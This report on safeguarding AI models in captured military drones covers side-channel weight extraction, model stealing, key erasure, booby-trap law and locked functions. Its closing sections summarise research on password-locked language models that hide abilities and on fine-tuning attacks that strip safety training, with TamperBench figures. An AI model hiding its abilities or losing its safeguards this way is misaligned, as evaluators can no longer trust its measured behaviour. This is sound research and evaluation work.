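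A captor can run the same image repeatedly and average the results, which reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of runs. Reducing the noise from 850 to 4 takes about 45,000 runs of each image, or nine billion measurements for 200,000 images. At two million measurements a day, roughly the pace on the Jetson Nano, this would take 12 years. Ten captured drones with the same model would reduce this to a little over one year, if their emissions were similar enough to combine.

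The figure of 850 is an indirect estimate from one team's equipment, and a state laboratory may have a quieter set-up. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better measurements alone would be enough and think a full copy needs new techniques. However, their simulations used floating-point numbers, and they leave open whether whole-number arithmetic would make the attack easier. This matters for drones because developers often convert models to 8-bit whole numbers to run them faster on small boards. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so one of the two obstacles would largely disappear.

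### A copy that is good enough

A network can still do its job with slightly wrong weights, whereas a decryption key must be exact. Under the Hamming distance model, the 5,000 measurements for the eight-layer network produced a functional copy, with many wrong weights but about the same accuracy as the original, 84 per cent on small pictures in ten categories. A functional copy took 20,000 measurements under the Hamming weight model.

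The errors do little harm because the network removes many of them. Between its large multiplications, a typical image network turns every negative number into zero, so an error in a negative value disappears if the value stays negative. Rounding also hides small differences. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible step, the altered network's partial sums matched the original's again within a few additions more than 80 per cent of the time.

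When the attack used 6,000 or 7,000 measurements, it recovered the weights for a category with the wrong sign. The copy consistently misjudged that category, and its accuracy fell sharply. Testing the copy on a few labelled pictures was enough to find the error, and reversing the signs fixed it.

The researchers also used the functional copy to design small changes to pictures, at most 5 steps out of 255 per pixel, intended to make the original network misclassify them. The original misclassified these pictures about as often as ones designed with its exact weights, and more often than ones designed on a substitute network that the researchers had trained separately on the same kind of data.

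These results were obtained without noise, so they do not show that a laboratory could get such a copy from a real Jetson. A captor might instead recover only part of a network. When the researchers kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, each additional recovered layer reduced the number of labelled pictures they needed and made their deceptive pictures more effective.

Extracting a model through its emissions would probably help less against a drone than against the researchers' test networks. The first layers leak most readily, but a captor can get nearly the same layers by downloading the public model that the drone's model was adapted from. The deep layers, which hold most of the owner's own training, are hard to extract through emissions. An owner could still make the attack easier by changing only a small set of weights when adapting the public model, as is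 common with language models. Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that the attacker then needs to extract only that set.

### Training a copy on the drone's answers

A captor can make a functional copy of the model by feeding images into the working onboard computer, recording the model's output for each one, and training a new model to give the same outputs. This requires no electrical measurements. Researchers call it distillation when the owner does it, usually to make a smaller model, and model stealing when someone else does.

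To copy the model from its answers, a captor needs a drone computer that still starts and accepts images, either from the drone's own camera pointed at a screen or from a simulated camera. The engineers who claimed to have run a Hornet's computer in a "cybernetic sleep" described this part of the method. The captor also needs a way to see the model's answers, many images like those the drone would encounter, a computer for training, and somebody who knows how to train a detector. Because the method doesn't require a chip laboratory, an armed group with one competent programmer might manage it.

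A captor can use the captured drone to label online combat footage, which usually comes without labels. A detector running at 30 frames a second can label 108,000 images in an hour. The labels will include the original model's mistakes, which may be a drawback for a captor who wants a good target recogniser but are useful to one who wants to deceive the original.

How much the captor learns from each image depends on how much of the model's output it can see. If the model outputs "lorry 0.60, tank 0.35, tree 0.05", the captor learns that this lorry looks somewhat like a tank to the model. If the output is only "lorry", the captor needs more images to learn the same thing. A steering command alone shows where the model places the target, but not how it classifies it.

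The copy is also reliable only for the kinds of images the captor used, so a captor who never shows the drone a snowy field won't learn how it behaves in snow. There appears to be no public study of how well a captor with a running drone and a large image archive could copy a military detector.

The method suits a captor who wants to deceive the owner's other drones. The captor can test camouflage patterns one by one on a running drone, but has to guess what to try next. With a copy whose weights it knows, the captor can also calculate how changing each pixel would shift the model's answer. It can therefore design a pattern on the copy and then check it on the captured drone. The copy doesn't have to be perfect, because this check reveals which patterns work only on the copy.

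Qaiss and colleagues trained their substitute network on ordinary labels, not on the target's answers. A network trained on those answers would probably share more of the target's mistakes, but their figures cannot show how many more.

In principle, an attacker can also recover a model's exact weights from its answers by choosing inputs carefully and solving for the weights. But Qaiss and colleagues note that these attacks need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, so they would not work on a typical drone detector.

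Companies that offer AI models over the internet can limit how many questions a customer asks, or blur the answers. Horvath and colleagues regard these countermeasures as the basic weakness of copying a model from its answers. The countermeasures don't transfer well to a drone, which has no server counting requests and must process images quickly to fly. Blurring the answers would also harm its steering. The owner can instead keep the names and scores the model produces inside a protected enclave, along with the code that uses them, and release only steering commands. This slows the captor down without slowing the model much, provided the model can run on the graphics chip without exposing those answers.

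### Hiding the emissions

Owners have more options against side channels, but most reduce speed or require a different chip. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys the main ones.

Masking hides each weight with a random number that changes on every run. To multiply an input x by a weight of 3, the chip might pick 9, add it to the weight, compute 12x and 9x separately, and subtract to get 3x. The power draw of either multiplication depends on a number the captor doesn't know, so it doesn't correlate with the weight unless the captor combines measurements from both. Masking at least doubles the arithmetic, and the functions between layers are harder to mask than multiplication. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues say in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025, revised 2026) that effective masking of a network needs custom circuits.

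Shuffling puts the multiplications in a new random order on each run, so the captor doesn't know which part of the signal corresponds to which weight. With 16 possible positions, a simple correlation attack could need up to 256 times as many measurements. The method suits chips that do calculations one at a time, but Kurian and colleagues consider it incompatible with the parallel design of graphics chips and AI accelerators.

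Balanced circuits switch the same number of bits whatever the data, but they make the chip larger and slower. A noise generator uses more power, which shortens a small drone's flight time. Metal shielding barely affects speed, but it adds cost and weight, and a captor can remove it.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues suggest a defence with less overhead for 16-bit models. A filter normally adds a constant, called the bias, at the end of its calculation. If the chip instead starts its running total from the bias rather than from zero, the captor has to guess the bias and the first weight together, with about four billion possible combinations instead of 65,000. This does not work for 8-bit models on the Jetson, where the bias and the running total have different number formats.

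A defence that works on chips already on sale is harder to find. Kurian and colleagues built one for Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator that runs a fixed set of operations and cannot choose between two instructions. They train several versions of each layer so that any combination works, with a training penalty that keeps the versions different from one another. The device uses a random version of each layer on every run. A network with four layers and two versions of each has 16 combinations, and a captor's measurements come from a mix of all of them.

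Because the chip cannot skip the unneeded versions of each filter, it calculates all of them, multiplies the unneeded results by zero and adds everything up. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points in the tests, but the extra calculations made the networks take 2.6 to 5.6 times as long to run, and the networks grew to as much as 4.3 times their original size. Even when the researchers protected only the first two layers of a version of EfficientNet, the time per image rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, which would cut a drone's processing rate from 51 frames a second to 16.

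The researchers measured the leak with a standard statistical test that compares measurements taken with a fixed input to those taken with random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as evidence of leakage. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer reduced the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only from 155 to 152. The researchers attribute the first layer's high score to the input, which their method doesn't hide. With eight versions and a much stronger penalty, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, although the peak stayed slightly above.

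That last result used only 20,000 measurements. The score grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a leak that scores 4 with 20,000 would score about 49 with the 3 million that *BarraCUDA* needed on the Orin Nano. The defence adds variation but leaves the average signal unchanged, so a captor who takes more measurements can still average some of the variation away. The researchers tested for leakage but did not try to extract any weights, so it is unclear how many more measurements a captor would need.

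## Erasing keys and destroying hardware after a loss

Encryption, enclaves and masking have to resist attack for as long as the captor keeps the drone. The owner can also try to erase the secrets before the captor starts work. Engineers call this zeroisation, because the simplest way to erase data is to overwrite it with zeros.

The best-known recent case of erasure involved an American MQ-9 Reaper that went down in the Black Sea in March 2023 after what Washington described as a collision with a Russian fighter. CNN quoted two American officials as saying that the drone's human operators remotely wiped its sensitive software as it descended, according to European Security & Defence's *Tensions raised in Black Sea region after downing of US MQ-9* (2023). "Whatever was of value is no longer of value," General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said in remarks carried by Stars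 and Stripes (2023). An American official told CBS News that the Russians had reached the debris site but would probably recover only pieces such as chunks of metal.

No outsider has confirmed the wipe, and American officials had good reason to sound reassuring. The wipe also required a working radio link and a crew with time to use it. A small drone at the front often comes down because the enemy has jammed its link, and a fully autonomous one may have no link at all, so these drones have to detect their own capture.

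### What a drone can sense

A draft security standard by NIST (2009), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes tamper evidence, such as a broken seal that an operator notices later, from tamper detection, in which the device senses the attempt and can respond. Tamper evidence is of little use to a drone's owner once the drone is in enemy hands.

| Sign of capture | How the drone can sense it | What else can cause it |
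|---|---|---|
| Opened case | A switch, a light sensor, or a mesh of fine wires around the electronics | Repairs, or a shell that cracks on landing |
| Crash | The motion sensor that the flight controller already uses | A rough landing or a nearby explosion |
| Lost link | No valid signal for a set time | Jamming, or a hill in the way |
| Unexpected location | Satellite positioning, or camera navigation | Jamming or false satellite signals |
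| Long stop away from base | Motors off and no movement | An emergency landing from which the crew could recover the drone |
| Connection to a test port | A monitor inside the chip | Maintenance |

Some commercial chips already include part of this. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) describes a monitor that watches the test port on a family of embedded processors and can erase a key held in battery-backed memory. It accepts signals from other sensors, so a drone maker could connect a crash detector. But the maker has to build the monitor into its own design and provide the casing and coatings.

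### Why the key goes first

Suppose a drone stores a 40-megabyte detector, encrypted with a 256-bit (32-byte) key. Storage that writes 200 megabytes a second would need 0.2 seconds to overwrite the detector and ten seconds to overwrite a 2-gigabyte language model. If the drone hits the ground at 20 metres a second with its computer 10 centimetres behind the nose, the computer has about 5 milliseconds before the impact reaches it.

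A key can be erased in that time. IBM (2023) states in a security policy that its 4770, a plug-in card that protects keys in data-centre computers, clears its most sensitive memory in less than a millisecond. The card keeps some of its other secrets in ordinary flash memory, encrypted under a key held in the fast-erasing memory, so erasing that key makes them unreadable.

Erasing a key is also more certain than overwriting the model it encrypts. Flash storage spreads its writes over many cells to even out wear, so overwriting a file may leave the old version intact on the chip. Even half a model is useful, since a captor can retrain the rest. If half of a 256-bit key survives, the captor still has to guess the other 128 bits, which no computer can do by trial and error.

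The drone can erase a key only if the key is stored in memory that the drone can overwrite. Fuses are unsuitable because they cannot be reset. If the chip derives its key from manufacturing differences, the owner can erase the correction data that the chip needs to reproduce the key.

While the AI is running, working memory holds a readable copy of its weights. Erasing the key leaves that copy intact, so a good response overwrites it too. Overwriting 40 megabytes at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 4 milliseconds, which might be just short enough to finish during the crash. The drone should then switch its computer off.

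### Where to keep the key

In the simplest design, the key stays aboard until a sensor triggers its erasure. The key memory has its own small battery, so the key survives a dip in the main supply during flight and the computer restarts normally. If the drone comes down gently in a field with its battery connected, erasure depends entirely on the sensors detecting the loss. That would have been difficult with the Dive-LD, which by the American account drifted until Iran picked it up, so there was no crash to detect. A lost link is also weak evidence that a vehicle has been lost when it is mostly out of radio contact.

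Another design keeps the key only in memory that loses its contents without power. A few bytes of memory draw very little current, so a capacitor, which stores charge, can preserve the key for a time the designer chooses. That time is roughly t = C × V / I, where C is the capacitor's size, V the voltage drop the memory can tolerate and I the current it draws. With a tolerable drop of 1 volt and a current of one millionth of an ampere, a common 10-microfarad capacitor preserves the key for about ten seconds. That covers a brief loss of power in flight but leaves a captor who unplugs the battery very little time to extract the key. With a 0.1-farad capacitor, the key would last more than a day.

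But the key doesn't fade while the battery stays connected. A half-full 100-watt-hour battery could run a 10-watt computer for five hours after landing, and the captor can connect another battery before the first runs out.

The third design never stores the key aboard. The crew supplies it at launch, by cable or short-range radio, so a drone stolen from a depot or lorry has no key. In the strictest version, the drone decrypts the model into working memory and immediately overwrites the key. Someone who captures the drone while it is still running may be able to copy the model, but won't find a key to open other files.

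If a drone restarts in flight and loses its key, headquarters could resend the key by radio, but jamming may block the message, and the drone requesting it may already be in enemy hands. The flight controller is a separate computer with few secrets, so the designer can let it keep flying the drone without the AI. A reusable drone might then get home if it can still navigate, while a one-way attack drone would probably fail its mission.

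To protect the ground units that hold these keys, crews could split each key into several parts using Shamir's secret sharing, which IBM's card supports. If the secret is 7, for example, the owner picks a line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three ground units one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point fits a line through any value. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps round, so that a single point gives no hint of the secret. If one of the three units is lost, its part doesn't reveal the key, and the other two can still rebuild it to keep the drones flying.

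There appears to be no public account of an armed force supplying model keys to attack drones in this way. None of the three designs helps much if the drone lands undamaged with its battery connected, unless a sensor detects this.

### What FIPS 140-3 tests

Buyers need a way to judge a manufacturer's claim that its hardware erases keys in time. In the United States and Canada, the usual standard for equipment that protects unclassified government data is FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test each product in eleven areas and give it one of four levels. AMD and the testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarise the physical requirements, which build up from level to level, as follows.

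| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, sensors on covers and doors that trigger erasure, barriers against probing through openings, and either protection against abnormal temperature and voltage or tests for their effects |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole enclosure, built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and defences against fault injection |

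A captor can bypass a Level 3 module's sensors by drilling through a side that has no door. A Level 4 module must detect an intrusion from any direction. The laboratory also checks how a Level 4 module behaves outside its normal temperature and voltage range, where a chip may miscalculate, and whether it resists deliberate faults like those the TU Berlin team used. At Levels 3 and 4, the laboratory tests any defences the module has against side-channel attacks. NIST describes this testing as the main change from the previous version, FIPS 140-2.

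IBM's 4770 reached Level 4 under the older version. IBM's policy for it lists no defences against "other attacks", which is where the older standard put power analysis. So a buyer should check which version a certificate refers to. The overall level can also hide differences between areas. Under the 2009 draft, a product's overall rating is its lowest rating in any area, but its maker may advertise a higher rating for physical security alone.

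Level 4 also requires operators to identify themselves in more than one way, for example with a card and a code. Crews could do this at launch, but a drone that restarts in the air has no operator aboard to do so. A drone maker might therefore adopt Level 4's physical protections without seeking a Level 4 certificate.

The certificate covers only the module, so it gives no assurance about an ordinary Jetson that receives a key or decrypted weights from a certified chip. NIST warns that meeting the standard "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Testing laboratories check products against requirements, and the certified level does not measure how many weeks a state laboratory would need to break into the module.

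### False alarms and missed captures

A device that erases its secrets when attacked will sometimes do so by accident. In the manual for an earlier card, the 4769, IBM (2021) warns that if tampering "or accident" sets off a sensor, the card erases its device key and never works again. This is reasonable in a data centre, where accidents are rare and the card can be replaced, but drones vibrate, freeze and land hard, any of which could set off a sensor.

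Data-centre temperature limits would suit a drone badly. The 4770 stops working, without erasing anything, below 0 or above 83 °C, and destroys its secrets below −38 or above 90 °C. On a winter morning in eastern Ukraine, a drone with these limits could not start its AI until something had warmed the module. A drone could still use two thresholds, locking its computer at the first suspicious sign and erasing the key only after a stronger one. If the owner has a copy of the key, they can reload it after a false alarm on the ground without losing the drone, but a false alarm in flight may end the mission.

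Suppose one sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per flight. That risk is acceptable for a one-way attack drone, but a reconnaissance drone that flies 100 missions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

The owner can require two sensors to agree before the drone erases its key. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of captures and gives a false alarm on one flight in a thousand, and their errors are independent, this reduces false alarms to one in a million flights but detects only about 90 per cent of captures. Over twenty captured drones, the chance that at least one still has its key rises from 64 per cent with a single sensor to 87 per cent. Erasing when either sensor reacts reduces that chance to about 5 per cent but gives twice as many false alarms as a single sensor. These figures are optimistic because real sensors do not err independently. For example,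 one jammer can affect both the link and the satellite position.

Every drone of a type carries the same model, so one failed erasure is enough to expose it. Unless erasure works nearly every time, a captor who collects enough drones will eventually find one that still holds the model and can be attacked.

A captor can also try to prevent the erasure by jamming the remote command, or by taking apart several drones in a laboratory to learn where the sensors are, even if those drones' keys are lost. Designers therefore try to make erasure the default. In the 4769, any loss of power erases the protected memory, so a captor cannot preserve its contents by cutting power to the sensors. An owner could similarly set a drone to erase its key unless it receives a signal from headquarters every few minutes.

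Erasing the keys whenever the link fails or satellite positions are wrong would defeat the purpose of an autonomous drone, which is to keep going in those conditions. However, those conditions are also among the best signs that the enemy has the drone. Treating jamming as capture would disable the AI when it is most needed, so relying on crash and case sensors instead seems better for one-way attack drones. These sensors should work against a front-line unit that simply opens the case, though a laboratory may get past them.

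### Malware in captured Ukrainian drones

In early April 2025, news sites reported that Ukraine was going beyond erasing its drones' secrets and planting malicious software in them to harm whoever reused them. These were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera feed. Russian units sometimes reprogram FPVs that jamming has brought down.

According to dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*, a Telegram channel run by a project that trains Russian drone operators described three kinds of malware. One supposedly burned out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone, another blocked new firmware from being installed, and the third stayed hidden until the Russians flew the drone, then let Ukrainians take control of it or learn the operator's location. Pro-Ukrainian users of X spread the complaints.

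The story came to seem more credible as other outlets repeated it, but their reports are not independent confirmations. Vikram Mittal, a defence writer for the American magazine Forbes, analysed the tactic using a Reddit post and video, which are quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of his article. McNabb (2025), in *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones*, presented the tactic as fact on 10 April. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* noted that the video "appears to originate from Russian sources". There appears to be no public technical analysis of the malware and no Ukrainian confirmation of it.

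The claim about blocked firmware is the easiest to believe, because ordinary locked firmware would look the same to a technician. Burning out a USB port would normally take extra circuitry as well as a program, and battle damage could also cause a short circuit. Taking over a reused drone is possible in principle, but the Ukrainians would need a radio link to it.

Even a false rumour could help Ukraine by slowing down workshops that want to get drones flying quickly. The Russian channel advised its readers to examine every captured drone with a USB analyser and disable the computer's other ports, which takes time. A rumour would do much less to protect an AI model, because a laboratory can remove the storage chip and read it without starting the drone's software.

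### Explosives on Starlink terminals

Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* describes a small explosive charge attached to the Starlink terminal of a Russian Molniya drone that came down about 40 kilometres from the front. The terminal is the antenna unit that connects the drone to SpaceX's satellite internet service. The main warhead had failed to explode and broken off on impact. The article appeared in a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, and its source is a Ukrainian Telegram channel about bomb disposal, which posted photographs. The channel also said that such mechanisms were becoming part of a broader Russian design strategy, but one drone is weak evidence for that.

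A dedicated charge makes sense because the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer survived the main explosion. It is less reliable than erasing a key, since a fingernail-sized memory chip may survive on a broken board. But it works on commercial equipment that its user cannot modify, and it may destroy identifying numbers that could help SpaceX block the terminal or trace its buyer.

Khomenko says in one account that the charge destroys the terminal if someone retrieves it, and in another that it does so if the main warhead malfunctions. If the charge goes off on impact, it is mainly a danger to whoever is nearby at the time. If it goes off when someone moves the terminal, it can kill a bomb-disposal technician, a farmer or a child. It could also kill the owner's own troops if they recover the drone. Even a charge meant to go off on impact can fail, as the main warhead did, and leave live explosives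 in the wreckage.

### When a self-destruct charge becomes a booby-trap

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) contains the most specific rules. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered especially cruel or indiscriminate, and has been in force since 3 December 1998, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

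Under the protocol, a booby-trap is a device "designed, constructed or adapted to kill or injure" that works unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. Erasing a key clearly falls outside this definition. So does malware that ruins a USB port, at least if its designer did not intend to hurt anyone.

A charge that destroys the electronics on impact also seems to fall outside it, because no person's action sets off the charge. Such a charge resembles what the protocol separately defines as a self-destruction mechanism, an automatic device that destroys the munition it belongs to.

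A charge that goes off when someone lifts the terminal is much closer to a booby-trap. The owner could argue that it was designed to destroy the terminal, but this is not very convincing, because anyone who wires explosives to go off in a person's hands can expect to injure that person. Nor is it very convincing to argue that nobody thinks a crashed attack drone is harmless, since a terminal lying apart from its warhead may look harmless, especially to a civilian.

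A charge that counts as a booby-trap isn't automatically illegal. The protocol bans booby-traps attached to certain things, such as the dead, medical equipment and children's toys. It also bans those "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are specifically designed and built to contain explosives, though it is arguable whether this second ban covers a factory-made terminal with a charge added later. In towns and villages away from ground combat, booby-traps are illegal unless they are on or close to a military objective or the user protects civilians, for instance with fences or warnings. Indiscriminate use is illegal everywhere, and users must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

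These duties are hard to meet with a drone. The protocol requires the party that lays a trap to record its location and makes that party responsible for clearing it. A soldier who sets a trap in a trench can record where it is, but an operator whose drone has lost its link may know only roughly where it fell, and cannot fence it off if it came down 40 kilometres behind enemy lines.

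## Locked functions and reduced export versions

An owner can also limit what a captor gains by choosing, before a drone flies, which capabilities to put in it. A locked function is a capability that is built into a product but works only if someone authorises it. An export version is a product made for a foreign buyer with some capabilities removed or reduced. Sellers use these measures mainly to restrict buyers, but both measures also determine what an enemy finds in a captured drone.

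### Four ways to withhold a capability

A manufacturer with a detector for eight types of military vehicle might want to sell a drone that attacks only five of them. It could train a separate model without examples of the other three. It could install the full detector and restrict attacks through a software setting, such as a list of permitted targets that the program checks before attacking. It could require an authorisation for the other three types that expires unless the buyer renews it. Or it could train the detector to ignore those three types unless it receives a secret signal along with the image.

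All four drones would behave the same way on a test flight without the authorisation or the signal. They would differ in how easily a captor with root access and time could undo the restriction. The table starts with the easiest.

| How the seller withholds the function | What the drone contains | What a captor with full access has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Software setting | The whole function | Change a value, or alter the program that reads it |
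| Authorisation with an expiry date | The whole function | Set the clock back, or remove the check |
| Lock trained into the model | The whole function, mixed into the weights | Retrain the model on some examples |
| Authorisation that includes a decryption key | The function in encrypted form | Find a drone that has received the key |
| Omission | Nothing | Build the function or get it elsewhere |

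A captor cannot unlock a function that the seller left out of the drone. It may still be able to build that function, but the captured drone gives it little more than a head start.

Leaving vehicle types out of an export model is effective only if it happens during training. In the hypothetical detector from the discussion of enclaves, the final layer has 257 values for each vehicle type. A manufacturer could delete the three unwanted types by removing 771 values, and the drone would no longer report them. But the deep layers would still tell those vehicles apart, so a captor would only have to train 771 new values to restore them.

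### Authorisations that expire

An expiring authorisation can be a short message, such as "drone 4471, attack without a link, valid until 30 June", which the seller signs the way it signs start-up software. A captor can't forge a new message, but it can reuse an expired one if it can give the drone a false date. If the drone gets the date from satellite signals, the captor can fake those signals on a workbench. A counter in the chip that only goes up makes it harder to set the clock back, but a captor who gets past secure boot can remove the expiry check.

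The authorisation is much stronger if it includes the key that decrypts the function. Until the key arrives, the drone contains only encrypted files, and a captor learns almost nothing about the function except its size. After that, the protection depends on the drone erasing the key on time. If the seller issues monthly keys and the enemy captures a drone on a random day, the key remains valid for about 15 days on average. A captor who copies the decrypted function in that time can keep using it indefinitely on their own computer, where the key's expiry has no effect.

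A drone lost in combat was probably on a mission that needed its best functions, so the buyer had probably unlocked them before take-off. Expiring keys therefore protect functions the buyer isn't using and drones stolen from a warehouse. They also stop an enemy front-line unit from flying a captured drone for months without modifying it.

### Settings that users have changed

The Chinese company DJI, which makes the popular Mavic camera drones, built a system called GEO into its drones to keep them below the legal height and out of restricted airspace. According to *Inside DJI's Flawed Bug Bounty Program* (Murison, 2017), hackers were finding ways round it from July 2017. In August, DJI began offering rewards for reports of flaws. Many applicants were also using such flaws to customise their own drones, and most of those offered a reward rejected DJI's terms, including one who gave up $30,000.

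These hackers were mostly hobbyists, and few had much to gain. In January 2025, DJI replaced its hard geographic limits in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

Soldiers have stronger reasons to remove a manufacturer's restrictions. Ordinary Mavics broadcast their identity and location, which endangers crews within range of enemy artillery. In CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal on terrorism from the US Military Academy at West Point, David Hambling writes that people modify Mavics "on an industrial scale" in the Ukraine war to stop these broadcasts. He doesn't say whether the same modifications remove flight limits. But they show that once somebody works out how to remove a built-in function from a mass-market drone, others can repeat the method across whole fleets.

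Car makers have met the same problem with features that customers pay to switch on. The TU Berlin researchers who extracted data from Tesla's Autopilot also attacked the computer that runs the car's screen. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) explains that a small separate computer, the gateway, stores a list of what each car may do, covering the heated rear seats, the level of driver assistance, the usable battery capacity and the car's region. The team gained root access to the screen computer by fault injection and changed the entry for the rear seat heaters. They had to repeat the fault attack at every start, but the changed setting survived a restart.

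Tesla told the researchers that, from software release 2022.44, changing the seat heater setting requires a valid signature. The gateway checks the signature, so an attacker with root access to the screen computer would also need to find a flaw in the gateway. Other settings already had this protection. A drone maker could do the same by storing the list of permitted functions in a separate chip.

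This would protect a drone less than it protects a car. Seat heaters are physical parts that respond to the gateway's list, but target recognition is software on the onboard computer. A captor who controls that computer can change the program so that it skips the permission check with the separate chip. The signature would still help against a buyer or front-line unit that could edit a setting but couldn't alter the program.

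Werling and colleagues also conclude that locking features in software gives people more reason to hack the product. For drones, this is a drawback of delivering the full version to everyone. A cheap export drone with a dormant swarm mode is worth more to an enemy laboratory than one without it, and the buyer also has a reason to break the lock. Unlike most captors, a buyer has undamaged drones, manuals and several years to work on it.

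### Rocket launchers and nuclear weapons

Governments also alter weapons before handing them over. On 5 December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the lorry-mounted HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. Ukraine had received 20 launchers since June, with guided rockets that reach almost 50 miles, according to the opening of the Journal's report, carried in AllSides' *U.S. Altered Himars Rocket Launchers to Keep Ukraine From Firing Missiles* (2022). Officials said the change reduced the risk of a wider war with Russia.

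The United States was already refusing to supply ATACMS, a longer-range missile that can fly nearly 200 miles, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*. The altered launchers therefore mattered only if Ukraine found the missiles elsewhere, and according to DW the modification would have stopped it from firing even those bought on the world market. Withholding the missiles was the harder restriction to get around, because a captor who restored a launcher would still have had no long-range missiles to fire from it.

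An analyst quoted by DW said the United States could reverse the limits. Reversibility is the main advantage of locking a function over leaving it out, since policy can change faster than a factory can deliver new hardware. The United States did later change its policy, and Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023. But a seller can send a missing software function over a secure connection within minutes, so it has much less reason to deliver the function in advance and lock it. The exceptions are functions that need extra hardware and buyers who may lose their connection in a war.

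Permissive action links, the best-known locks on weapons, are a poor model for drones, although drone locks also use codes. The links prevent an American nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, largely because it had stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries and wanted to be sure that nobody could use one without the president's permission.

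A nuclear weapon works only if its components act in a precise sequence, and designers build the lock deep into the mechanism that produces that sequence. Tearing out the lock is likely to ruin the mechanism. Some of these locks also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. In a drone's software, the check that locks a function is usually separate from the function itself, and a captor who makes a mistake while removing the check can restore the files from a copy and try again.

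Nuclear weapons are also few and guarded. If one went missing, its owner would send troops to find it, so the lock has to hold only until they do. An army would rarely do that for an attritable drone. A permissive action link prevents a thief from firing a nuclear weapon soon after stealing it, but it would not stop a state with a nuclear laboratory from taking the weapon apart and reusing its material. An expiring authorisation gives a drone similar protection against a front-line unit that captures it. But a captor who unlocks the drone's software can copy it onto thousands of drones, whereas a thief who defeats the lock on a nuclear weapon can use only that weapon.

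### Locks trained into a model

A captor can find and change an ordinary setting because it sits in the program code. Researchers have tried putting the restriction in the model's weights instead, where there is no single value to change. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this with language models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test whether safety evaluators could uncover a model's hidden abilities.

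Researchers trained each model on two kinds of example. When a question came with a password, the training answer was a good one. When the same kind of question came without a password, the answer came from a much weaker model. A locked model therefore solved programming problems well for anyone with the password and badly for everyone else. The drone equivalent would be a detector that reports tanks only when it receives a secret number with each image.

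The researchers then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on new examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, one good example was often enough to restore most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries less information. A drone's detector also gives short answers, so a captor may need a few hundred labelled pictures rather than one, and can collect that many in a day.

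Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password, so a captor who retrained a detector on pictures of tanks might also restore its ability to recognise artillery. Fine-tuning on examples from outside the locked subjects worked much less well.

When the researchers had no good examples to train on, they sometimes unlocked the model by rewarding its correct answers. This failed in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it hardly ever answered correctly. In a small artificial task, unlocking models that were locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked afterwards. A manufacturer could lock its models from the start, but it would gain little if the captor needed 800 pictures instead of 200.

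Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to resist fine-tuning, so their results set a low bar. Tamper-resistant training makes that effort. The best-known method, TAR, also dates from 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack achieves less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

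K(θ) + c × B(A(θ)),

where K measures how badly the model does its permitted work, A(θ) is the model after the simulated attack, B measures how well the forbidden ability has returned, and c sets how much the developer cares about blocking it. The weakness is in A. The developer can simulate only some attacks, and the real attacker is free to use another.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such defences hold up against an attacker who searches for the best method. The study ran nine kinds of attack, each in 40 configurations, on 21 openly published language models, five of which had special defences. It then scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, counting only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74.

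TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it also greatly reduced the model's general ability. Even before any attack, the model with TAR scored about 0.18 on the general test, against 0.45 for the unprotected one. The test offers ten answers to each question, so guessing would score about 0.10. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. A drone that lost as much of its ability to recognise permitted targets would be useless to its buyer.

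Another defence, Booster, did well against an attacker limited to 64 training steps with 2 per cent harmful examples, cutting one model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It made little difference against a full-strength attack, and a captor has no reason to stop after 64 steps.

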